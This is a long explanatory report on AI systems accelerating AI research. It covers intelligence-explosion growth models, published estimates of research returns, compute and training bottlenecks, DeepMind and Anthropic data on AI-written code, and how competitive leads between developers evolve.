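AI can feed back into AI research in several ways, which differ mainly in how long one round takes. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists better tools for making chips, better chip designs for existing factories, cheaper or more effective training of the next model, changes to a model's own weights, and changes to the code around the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine belongs to the last kind. A new way of printing chips can take decades to develop and a better training method can take months, but some changes to the surrounding code take seconds. The fast loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same.

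*From AGI to ASI* adds a loop through data, in which models select or write the training material for their successors. There is also an economic loop, in which better AI earns more money to pay for more chips and data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include this loop in their broadest model but expect it to run more slowly than the others.

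Most analyses hold hardware fixed and look only at software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that developers can use better software almost at once, while new factories and data centers take years. Holding hardware fixed leaves out much of recent progress. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute, the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.5, spending grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. With hardware fixed, only the algorithmic gains remain, and the question is how much AI could speed them up.

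### The simplest model

Let *S* be the software level, the amount of capable AI work that a fixed stock of hardware can do, and let *E* be the research accumulated so far. Suppose that AI already does all the research, so that research accumulates in proportion to the software level. Then, with both quantities set to 1 at the start,

$$S = E^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = kS.$$

The exponent *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times the software level doubles when accumulated research doubles once. The constant *k* only sets the units of time.

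To double *S*, the AIs must multiply *E* by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. The next doubling requires the same multiplication from a starting point that is already 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times higher, so it takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research. But the AIs now work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. The result depends on whether *r* is below, equal to or above 1. In the table, the first doubling takes six months in every case.

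| Returns *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |

With *r* = 0.7, progress never stops but keeps slowing down. With *r* = 1, it is exponential. With *r* = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that if the first takes six months, infinitely many fit into about four and a half years. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a more extreme version in 1985, in which each doubling of speed needs no more work than the last. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so infinitely many fit into four years.

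Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a quantity to become infinite. Like a model of exponential growth in an animal population, the model could fit well for a while and then fail when something it omits becomes important. It assumes that research needs only AI labor, that improvements arrive continuously, that AI can do every research task, and that software can always improve further. Relaxing any of these assumptions can slow the loop.

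### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate *r* by comparing two growth rates. If research effort grows by a steady percentage each year, accumulated research eventually grows at the same rate, and the software level grows *r* times as fast, measured in logarithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed task has fallen, and finds that efficiency grew at 0.92 per year (a factor of about 2.5). The number of staff at leading laboratories grew at 0.86 per year (a factor of about 2.4), so the estimate of *r* is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

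Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates from Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025); Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025); Erdil and colleagues' *Estimating Idea Production* (2024); and Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), published by the research group Epoch AI.

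| Source | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1–4 | Efficiency gains and research inputs in several areas |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
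| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Compute needed for fixed tasks |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only two of the ranges exclude values below 1. The estimates are also sensitive to the choice of data. Cunningham and colleagues put growth in both algorithmic efficiency and research effort at threefold a year, which gives exactly 1. But the published efficiency figures they collect include 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at the largest scale and tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in effort, those would give 0.83 and 2.1.

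Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the true value might differ from all of these estimates. Compute grew quickly throughout the period the data cover, so some gains credited to software may have depended on larger machines, which would make the estimates too high. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting people who published papers in a field, and their result depends on how broadly the field is defined. The models have also been compared only with growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates of an intelligence explosion.

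A deeper problem is deciding what the software level should measure. In most of these models it measures efficiency, so a thousand copies of a mediocre researcher count the same as one brilliant researcher who uses as much compute as all of them combined. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than the best person in the field. But a direct measure of ability has no natural unit. Ord gives the example of chess, where the ratings of the best programs have risen roughly in a straight line, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. How often ability has doubled therefore depends on which measure is used.

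Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results across three areas of AI research to get an *r* of about 1.4, and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. If these estimates are right and nothing else slows the loop, progress could become ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

That calculation has an extra parameter, *λ*, which describes how much the pace rises when more researchers work at the same time. The average value of *λ* is 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace by more than 2.6. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that *λ* is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. With the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if *λ* = 1, as in the simplest model, and 44 months if *λ* = 0.5. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but loops with the same *r* can run at very different speeds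 depending on *λ*.

Forecasters expected much less. In an August 2025 study by the evaluation organization METR, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert put the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029 at 20%. The median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) put it at 8%.

### Experiments need compute

AI researchers usually have to test ideas by running experiments, and if hardware is fixed, a self-improvement loop cannot add computers to run more of them. How much this slows the loop depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. If it is above 1, plentiful labor can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, compute limits the pace of research no matter how much labor is added.

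Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions for an explosion once AI can replace human researchers completely. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is still *r* > 1. If it is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labor's weight in research must exceed 1, so an *r* of 1.2 would be enough only if compute's weight were less than a sixth. If it is below 1, progress explodes only if it would also have done so with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

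They then estimated the elasticity from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. If companies respond to such a change by shifting strongly towards compute, then compute and labor are substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, which means companies can easily substitute one for the other.

But as models grow, useful experiments may have to grow too. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

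The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The error doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

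A limit set by compute could still leave room for a large burst. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula in which compute and labor are moderate complements, with an elasticity of about 0.83. If both have equal weight and labor grows by a factor *n*, the pace of research grows by

$$\left(\frac{1 + n^{-0.2}}{2}\right)^{-5}.$$

On this formula, ten times as much labor makes research 2.8 times as fast, a thousand times as much makes it 10 times as fast, and unlimited labor makes it 32 times as fast. A thousandfold increase is a reasonable example because leading companies employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer could already run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. Further growth in AI labor would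 add comparatively little. At a constant pace of research, each doubling of the software level takes longer than the last, and with *r* = 1.2 it takes 1.8 times as long.

Better software may raise this limit, because it also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If experiments can stay the same size, doubling software efficiency doubles both the AI labor and the number of experiments. But if experiments must match the scale of the largest models, the same efficiency gains also raise that scale, and the number of experiments stays the same. So the main disagreement is whether small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and expect that more research might improve such predictions.

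Fixed hardware could also limit the value of a good algorithm once researchers have found it. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains when there is plenty of compute for training but relatively small ones when there is little. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which better algorithms raise ability only until they have caught up with the available training compute. They also suggest, more hopefully, that developers may have found algorithms suited to large machines because they expected their machines to keep growing, and might have found others if they had not.

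### Training takes time

The simplest model treats improvement as continuous, but a new AI cannot help with research until it is built. Ord calls the length of one round of the loop the "generation time". If this time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so there is no singularity, meaning infinite improvement in finite time, however large the finite gain per round. If the rounds shorten quickly enough, even a fixed gain per round is enough for a singularity.

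Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. Suppose that each generation doubles the software level and takes at least three months, that *r* is 1.2, and that the first doubling takes six months. Each doubling is shorter than the last until, after six doublings and a little more than two years, they reach the three-month minimum. Software then doubles every three months, a 16-fold improvement each year. By the time the model without this minimum reaches infinity, software in the model with it has improved more than 30,000-fold.

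Growth can still accelerate with a fixed generation time if each generation brings a bigger gain than the last, but Ord points out that the growth curve never becomes vertical. An AI measure that grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on would grow faster than exponentially without reaching a singularity. Ord also warns that we cannot tell from returns measured over a limited period whether a process will eventually explode.

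Developers can shorten the wait by continuing to improve an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient, but neither is likely to bring the generation time close to zero. Ord therefore thinks it plausible that a loop would speed up as AI shortens each round, settle into much faster exponential growth, and then level off.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Before AI can do every research task, people have to do the rest. They become the bottleneck, though a less severe one as their list of tasks gets shorter, because the same number of people can concentrate on fewer things. Tadepalli's model makes this precise. If AI can perform a share *α* of the tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is *σ*, then unlimited AI labor speeds up research by at most a factor of

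$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}.$$

With no substitution between tasks (*σ* = 0), AI that can do half the tasks at most doubles the pace, and AI that can do 90% speeds it up at most tenfold. With Tadepalli's baseline of *σ* = 0.61, the limits are about 6-fold and 370-fold. The limits therefore depend heavily on whether extra work on automated tasks can partly make up for neglecting the others.

In this model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough and also to cut the computing power it uses quickly enough. If AI only learns new tasks, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more of them and can do less of each. The *r* of 1.07 in the table above measures the improvement in efficiency. The equivalent figure for taking over tasks is 3.45, which Tadepalli derives from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete.

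Both figures are above 1, but both are uncertain, and the second ranges from 0.60 to 8.22. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, both conditions held in 49%. In another 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but did not become cheaper to run fast enough. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on how wide a range is used for each input. Uncertainty about how fast AI becomes cheaper to run accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

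The model also assumes that the share of tasks AI cannot do keeps shrinking at a steady rate relative to the software level. If a few tasks turned out to be much harder than the rest, the limit would stop rising. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks these might be.

Uneven progress could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts", though they think the present loop is still too weak to sustain itself. Suppose a training process has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that step needed no compute, the whole process would use half as much as before, so its efficiency would only double. The loop could accelerate sharply at first and then stall until AI learned to improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest early gains where results are easy to check, such as in making models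 run more efficiently, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

A shortage of data could also slow the loop. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can instead learn from their own attempts, as long as a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. That suits much of AI research better than biology, where an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment. A loop could therefore make AI better at writing efficient code long before it made AI better at most other work.

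### Ceilings on software

Even a loop with no bottlenecks will end. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that growth in finite systems will slow long before a singularity and follow an S-shaped curve.

The ceiling matters as much as the returns. If software could become a thousand times better, the loop would have room for ten doublings. In the first table, a loop with *r* = 1.2 takes about three years to get there and a loop with *r* = 1 takes five. The faster loop gives people less time to react, but both end at the same level because the ceiling determines how large the burst becomes.

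Some ceilings would apply to every developer. No system can predict a chaotic process perfectly, and any machine can do only so much useful thinking with a given amount of energy. Other ceilings depend on developers' choices. Ord points out that the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm, and the best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits of computing. Missing training data could limit particular skills even in a very capable system.

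Ord also allows for progress to stall much earlier because of limitations in the AI that started the process. That AI would then limit how far an explosion could go, much as the first program in Harris's tree limits what its descendants can become. In the simplest model, by contrast, a low starting software level makes the loop start more slowly but puts no later level out of reach.

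## How much AI speeds up AI research today

The simplest growth models in the previous section assume that AI does all of the research. Today AI does part of it, and AI companies hold most of the evidence on how much this helps. They publish figures on AI's share of the work and, less often, on how fast their models improve. That share has risen steeply since 2024, but the only company to publish a trend in its models' improvement reports no clear change in the rate.

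### What Google DeepMind measured

The most detailed account is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026 when the company released the model. Its new assessment of how far AI has automated the company's own research finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Speeding up one step counts as end-to-end acceleration only if it brings better models sooner. The report also finds that AI is automating some components of the research while people remain involved.

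The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) that AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code. But in September agents handled only 11.9% of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) entirely on their own, up from 7.5% in April, and people checked every change before release.

DeepMind tracks the models themselves with an index that combines 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points per month before April 1, 2026 and by 0.118 points per month afterwards, but the difference is not statistically significant.

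This is weaker evidence against a speed-up than it sounds. The newer rate is 30% higher, which would be a considerable acceleration if real, but the data can't distinguish it from no change. Over six months the difference adds up to about 0.16 points, less than two months of progress at the old rate, so a single strong model could account for it. Argon is above the trend, and DeepMind credits more investment and computing power. Because these inputs were also growing, even a clear acceleration would have been hard to attribute to AI's help.

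The assessment also draws on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. People at DeepMind still choose the research directions, design the experiments and work out why a training run has gone wrong, and Argon solves only about half of the tasks in an internal test. DeepMind rates the risk from AI speeding up AI research as low for now. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the leading companies increasingly make such "holistic" assessments, running a variety of tests and then making an overall judgment. He thinks this works only in a company with a strong safety culture, though he has found the companies' practical decisions reasonable so far.

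### What its executives say

At about the same time, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models already helping to create the next Gemini. This doesn't contradict the report, because Brin was describing who does the work, while the report's main finding is about how quickly results arrive.

A later remark by Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of DeepMind in August, is harder to reconcile with the report. In a *Financial Times* interview at the end of November, he attributed faster development and performance gains to advances in recursive self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. DeepMind had released three more Gemini 4 models since Argon, so its position may have changed by then.

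But Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the effect. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he credited much of the improvement to investments and bets made six or seven months earlier, and insisted there had been no big sudden change. Those bets would date from around May, when agents were completing less than a tenth of DeepMind's code changes on their own. So the interview is good evidence that the head of the laboratory thinks AI's help matters, but it doesn't overturn the October measurements.

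A quick succession of releases is not a good measure of progress, because companies can tune one large model in several ways and release each version separately. Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that Logan Kilpatrick, a member of DeepMind's technical staff, pointed to versions a few weeks apart as a sign that the loop of AI helping to develop AI was speeding up. Kilpatrick also described Gemini 4 as the company's largest pre-training run so far (pre-training is the first and usually biggest stage of building a model), and a larger run would normally produce a better model even without help from AI.

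### How a large speed-up shrinks

AI wrote 25% of new code at Google in October 2024, 50% by the fall of 2025, and later 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share written by people therefore fell from three quarters to one quarter. If typing code had been what limited research, research could have gone three times as fast.

Researchers also read, discuss, plan, wait for experiments and puzzle over the results. Suppose coding takes a share *c* of their time and AI makes it *s* times as fast. Their overall speed then rises by a factor of

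$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/s}.$$

| Share of time spent coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding four times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 1.82 | 2.50 |

Google reports that agents and developers working together finished a complex code migration six times as fast as they could have a year earlier. A migration, which moves existing software to a new system, is nearly all coding, so it belongs at the extreme end of this table, unlike most research.

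The gain shrinks again because labor is only one input to research. If coding fills 40% of researchers' time and becomes four times as fast, they get 1.43 times as much done. Under Forethought's formula from the previous section, this makes software research only about 1.19 times as fast. Software accounts for a bit less than half of the growth in effective compute, so total growth would be about 9% faster. Similarly, AlphaEvolve made one part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by only 1%.

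The same assumptions allow a rough check on DeepMind's index. If the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, AI alone could explain the 30% faster trend only if it made the company's researchers nearly three times as productive as before April. That seems unlikely when 88% of changes still need a person, so DeepMind's own explanation, that compute and investment grew, is more plausible.

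The 88% figure is also ambiguous because it combines changes that needed one small correction with changes that people mostly made themselves. If those changes take as much human time as before, and the other 12% take none, each hour of human work yields 14% more changes than it used to. If AI has halved the human time spent on the 88%, each hour yields 2.3 times as many.

### More code is not the same as more output

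Anthropic published larger numbers in June 2026. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before it launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it.

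If these figures are accurate, AI's code has mostly added to human code rather than replaced it. If people wrote up to 20% of eight times as much code, each engineer was still merging as much as 1.6 times the human-written code that engineers merged in 2024. Some of the additional code must be work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Staff estimates also suggest that the additional code is worth less on average, since eight times as much code brought only about four times as much output.

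Anthropic warns that its numbers probably overstate the true gain, and has said that reviewing AI-written code has become a new bottleneck. Surveys can also mislead because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's randomized trial in the first half of 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the trial is weak evidence about today's speed-up, but it shows that survey answers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds people up or slows them down.

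Anthropic has also tested agents on an open research problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving the problem in 800 hours of combined work. That is about ten times what two people work in an ordinary week, so the comparison doesn't show that agents are better per hour. But agents can work in parallel, so a company could fit 800 hours of their work into a few days.

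This is the best evidence here that AI can do more than write the code people ask for. But it covers a single project, and people chose the problem. It therefore doesn't show how well agents would choose problems, which DeepMind's staff say is one of the jobs they still do themselves.

### The public record of algorithms

Outsiders can check published algorithms more easily than company records. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) concluded that the public record of algorithmic optimization, the search for more efficient ways to compute things, "does not yet show an appreciable acceleration". It found that AI has made more of a difference in discovering mathematical results and software vulnerabilities.

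METR's researchers call the result somewhat puzzling. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported beating the best known solutions to all five optimization problems they attempted, using a simple model and very little computing. If progress takes so little, new records should be common everywhere.

Published research may not include all of the progress, because AI companies often announce that their tools have found efficiencies in their own systems and don't have to publish the details. But a new record on an automatically scored problem may not be very useful. AlphaEvolve and similar systems work best on such problems, and someone still has to decide which problems matter and fit the solution into a working system.

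The lack of acceleration matters more in AI research than it would elsewhere. A software loop is supposed to speed up improvements in algorithms, and those improvements are easy to score, so one would expect to see the loop's effects there early.

### What the measurements imply about the loop

As long as people do most of the research and research effort grows by a steady percentage each year, software improves by a steady percentage too, whatever the returns to research, *r*. A steady rate of improvement is therefore not evidence that *r* is close to 1, the value at which a fully automated loop grows exponentially. The three growth cases, in which progress slows, holds steady or accelerates, diverge only after AI makes up a large part of total research labor.

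In the same model, a one-time boost from AI speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose AI suddenly makes research 20% faster and then gets no better at helping, while research effort keeps tripling every year. Software at first improves 20% faster. But as accumulated research catches up with the higher pace, each further doubling of it takes more work, and the speedup shrinks by more than half within eight months. Software ends up about two months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That lead is the same for every value of *r*, so even a perfect measurement of it would not show which growth case applies.

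A self-sustaining loop needs AI's contribution to keep rising as the models improve. The best published sign of such a rise is the growing share of DeepMind's code changes that agents complete alone, but its two data points fit very different forecasts. If the share keeps growing in a straight line, from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, it reaches half in the spring of 2030. If instead the odds of an agent finishing a change alone keep growing by the same factor each month, as when a fitter variant spreads through a population, the share reaches half around May 2028. Both calculations assume that the remaining changes are no harder to automate than the ones agents already handle.

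Current measurements are consistent with AI speeding up its own development, but too weakly to drive progress. AI probably makes research faster, perhaps by a few tens of percent, and growth in compute and spending still accounts for most of the improvement in models. That estimate could be far off because it relies on one company's index and on assumed weights for labor and compute. It is also for autumn 2026, and the models that companies use internally are ahead of the ones they have released.

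Limited compute could also keep the loop weak. DeepMind researchers are trying to get around this with Dream-RSI, a system that builds simulators from records of agents' past searches and uses them to test thousands of search strategies without repeating the compute-intensive experiments. If these simulators are reliable, extra AI labor would be worth more than Forethought's formula implies. But because they are built from past searches, they may be least reliable on unfamiliar problems, where researchers most need results.

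### Forecasts and better measures

The consultancy Gladstone AI questioned specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a report published in October 2026. According to iXBT, they expected recursive self-improvement to begin in full within 3 to 12 months (about January to October 2027), and perhaps sooner if governments do not intervene. These specialists know about models and results that outsiders have not seen. Even so, agents would have to improve much faster than the published trend to go from completing an eighth of the code changes alone to running the whole research process within a year.

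Experts at a July 2025 workshop were more divided. *When AI Builds AI*, the workshop report by Newman, Khan and colleagues, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a split between observers who think fully automated AI research is coming and others who regard AI's role as a "mundane extension of existing software tools". The figures from 2026 have not settled this, because an AI that writes most of the code while people decide what to build fits the second view but would also be expected in the early stages of full automation.

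In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose what data to collect on AI's role in AI research. They argue that existing evidence, mainly benchmarks, may not show how much research AI automates in practice, or whether it speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. One measure they propose is the share of AI research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than salaries. That share should rise if AI takes over researchers' work.

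Anecdotes of this kind already exist. Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement, wrote that the loop "shifts into a new gear" when the team refining a model asks for a quota of Argon's time instead of raw chips. But the capital share would also rise if companies ran bigger experiments, as they have done for years without much help from AI. Telling the two explanations apart would require companies to report how much of their research compute goes to running AI workers and how much to experiments.

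## Whether a lead in hardware or time grows or disappears

Companies that use AI in their own research also compete with one another. The effect of this self-improvement loop on the competition depends on whether it lets one company pull steadily away or rivals keep catching up, so a loop that adds little to the overall pace could still decide the winner, and a strong one might not. In the simplest model of the loop, a head start and better hardware affect the gap between companies differently.

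### Two developers on one curve

A developer with more compute can run more AI researchers. With compute *C*, the growth law for accumulated research *E* becomes

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = k\,C\,E^{\,r}.$$

Two developers with the same *r* and *k* move along the same curve. A head start puts one further along it, while extra compute makes one move faster.

Suppose first that both have the same compute, and that the leader's accumulated research starts at 1 and the follower's at 0.8. Suppose also that the leader would double its accumulated research in a year if it kept its initial pace.

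| Returns *r* | Time for the leader to reach 100 | Follower's research at that moment | Follower's software level, as a share of the leader's | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 years | 98 | 99% | 2.5 months |
| 1 | 4.6 years | 80 | 80% | 2.7 months |
| 1.5 | 1.8 years | 21 | 10% | 2.8 months |

The delay is the time the follower needs to get from 0.8 to 1, and it stays constant because the follower then repeats the leader's path exactly. The ratio between them depends on how much the leader grows during that delay. With *r* = 0.5, the delay is two and a half months. Growth has slowed to about 10% a year by the time the leader reaches 100, so the follower is only 2% behind. With *r* = 1.5, the delay is less than three months, but the leader grows from 21 to 100 in that time, so the follower is at 21 when the leader reaches 100. Two months later, the leader's research reaches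 infinity in the model, while the follower's is at 72.

With the same delay, a relative lead can shrink to nothing or grow enormously. The absolute gap starts at 0.2 and grows in all three cases, to 2, 20 and 79.

If both developers start with the same research but the leader permanently has twice the compute, the follower takes twice as long to reach any given level, so its delay keeps growing. When the leader's research level reaches 100, the follower's is 30 if *r* = 0.5, 10 if *r* = 1, and 3.3 if *r* = 1.5.

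If *r* = 0.5, accumulated research eventually grows with the square of the product of compute and time, so the total of a leader with twice as many machines settles at four times the follower's. The leader's software is then twice as good, and with twice the machines it gets four times as much AI work done. For any *r* below 1, the research ratio settles at 2<sup>1/(1−*r*)</sup>, which is about 10 for *r* = 0.7 and nearly 60 for *r* = 0.83, the estimate from computer chess. If *r* = 1, the ratio grows without limit because the leader's total is always the square of the follower's. The leader has 100 when the follower has 10, and 10,000 when the follower has 100. If *r* = 1.5, the leader's total reaches infinity when the follower's has reached only 4.

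Low returns to self-improvement nearly erase a head start but amplify a hardware advantage, while higher returns amplify both. Fast growth alone never helps a follower with worse hardware catch up.

More compute can make up for a late start. A developer that starts 2.7 months behind with twice the leader's compute catches up after 2.7 months, whatever *r* is. With only 10% more compute it needs 27 months, which is too late if *r* = 1.5, because the leader's growth runs to infinity after two years.

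### What lets a follower catch up

These calculations assume that neither developer learns anything from the other. In practice followers copy, which changes the result for a lead in hardware. Without copying, the follower's delay would keep growing. If the follower can always use the methods the leader had four months ago, its delay levels off at no more than about four months, however many more machines the leader owns.

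A fixed delay creates a larger gap when growth is faster. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a four-month delay leaves the follower behind by a factor of 1.4. If a self-improvement loop made progress ten times as fast, the same delay would leave it behind by a factor of 39. The gap would stay the same only if copying also became ten times as fast.

The quickest way to copy the leader is to get its model. A developer that steals the leader's weights, or downloads them because the leader published them, catches up at once. If it has half the leader's compute, it then falls behind by half a month each month. Getting new weights every six months would keep it within three months of the leader.

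Rivals can also learn from a model without having its weights. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether companies with a tenth of the frontier's compute can catch up. Ho judges a method by whether it helps the company with less compute more than it helps the leader, since a method that helps both equally leaves the gap at tenfold.

Inventing better algorithms does little to help companies that are behind catch up. Companies short of compute have strong reasons to find efficient methods, but experiments need compute too, and richer companies can outbid them for researchers. Copying published or leaked ideas helps only slightly more. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first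 one. But leaders can copy ideas too, and a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run.

Training on a stronger model's outputs, loosely called distillation, favors the follower. Ho guesses that it can cut the compute needed several-fold, though not tenfold. Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model of nearly the same size scored 62.1%, and one with about a twenty-fifth as many active parameters scored 33.8%. Leading companies can also prevent this kind of copying by keeping their best models private.

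If the leader and the follower face the same limit on software improvement, the follower's software eventually catches up even without copying. In the earlier example of a loop with *r* = 1.2 and room for a thousandfold improvement, the leader reaches the limit in about three years, and a follower with half the compute reaches it in about six. After that their software is equally good, but the leader still has twice as much compute. The follower can close the hardware gap only by buying or renting more compute, which depends partly on how much hardware is available.

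### Spare hardware

Several writers expected a lot of hardware to be idle, or at least cheap, when the first capable AI arrived. Salamon (2011) argued that if software is what holds AI back, machines able to run it at far more than human speed may already exist by the time someone writes it. This surplus is usually called a hardware overhang.

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) responded to the argument that cheap processors would bring human-level AI within a few decades of matching the brain's power. They argued that this forecast is too confident if software is the bottleneck, but that a longer wait also lets more hardware accumulate. In his blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg therefore expects an early takeoff to be slower and more predictable than a late one. If hardware per dollar keeps improving by 50% a year,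 as it does today, a ten-year delay in the software would let the same budget run 58 times as many copies on the first day.

A hardware overhang makes a software lead more valuable and an existing hardware lead less valuable. The first developer with the right program can multiply its digital workforce by renting machines instead of waiting years for factories to build them. A rival that copies the program can do the same, so the leader benefits only as long as it keeps the program to itself.

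Modern AI fits this picture only partly. Developers needed enormous computers to build their models, so capable software did not arrive in a world full of idle machines. But training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it, and the same machines can do both. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer might be able to run two million AI researchers, which would be an overhang of this kind.

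Spare computing capacity also helps only developers who are allowed to use it. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the US government had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips in Asia to Chinese companies. This left the region with surplus computing capacity while Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, was reportedly delaying models because it didn't have enough.

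### One team or the whole economy

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a long debate, centered on whether copying outpaces a self-improvement loop. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their word for AI that improves itself very quickly, and they disagreed about whether such growth would happen inside one project or across the economy.

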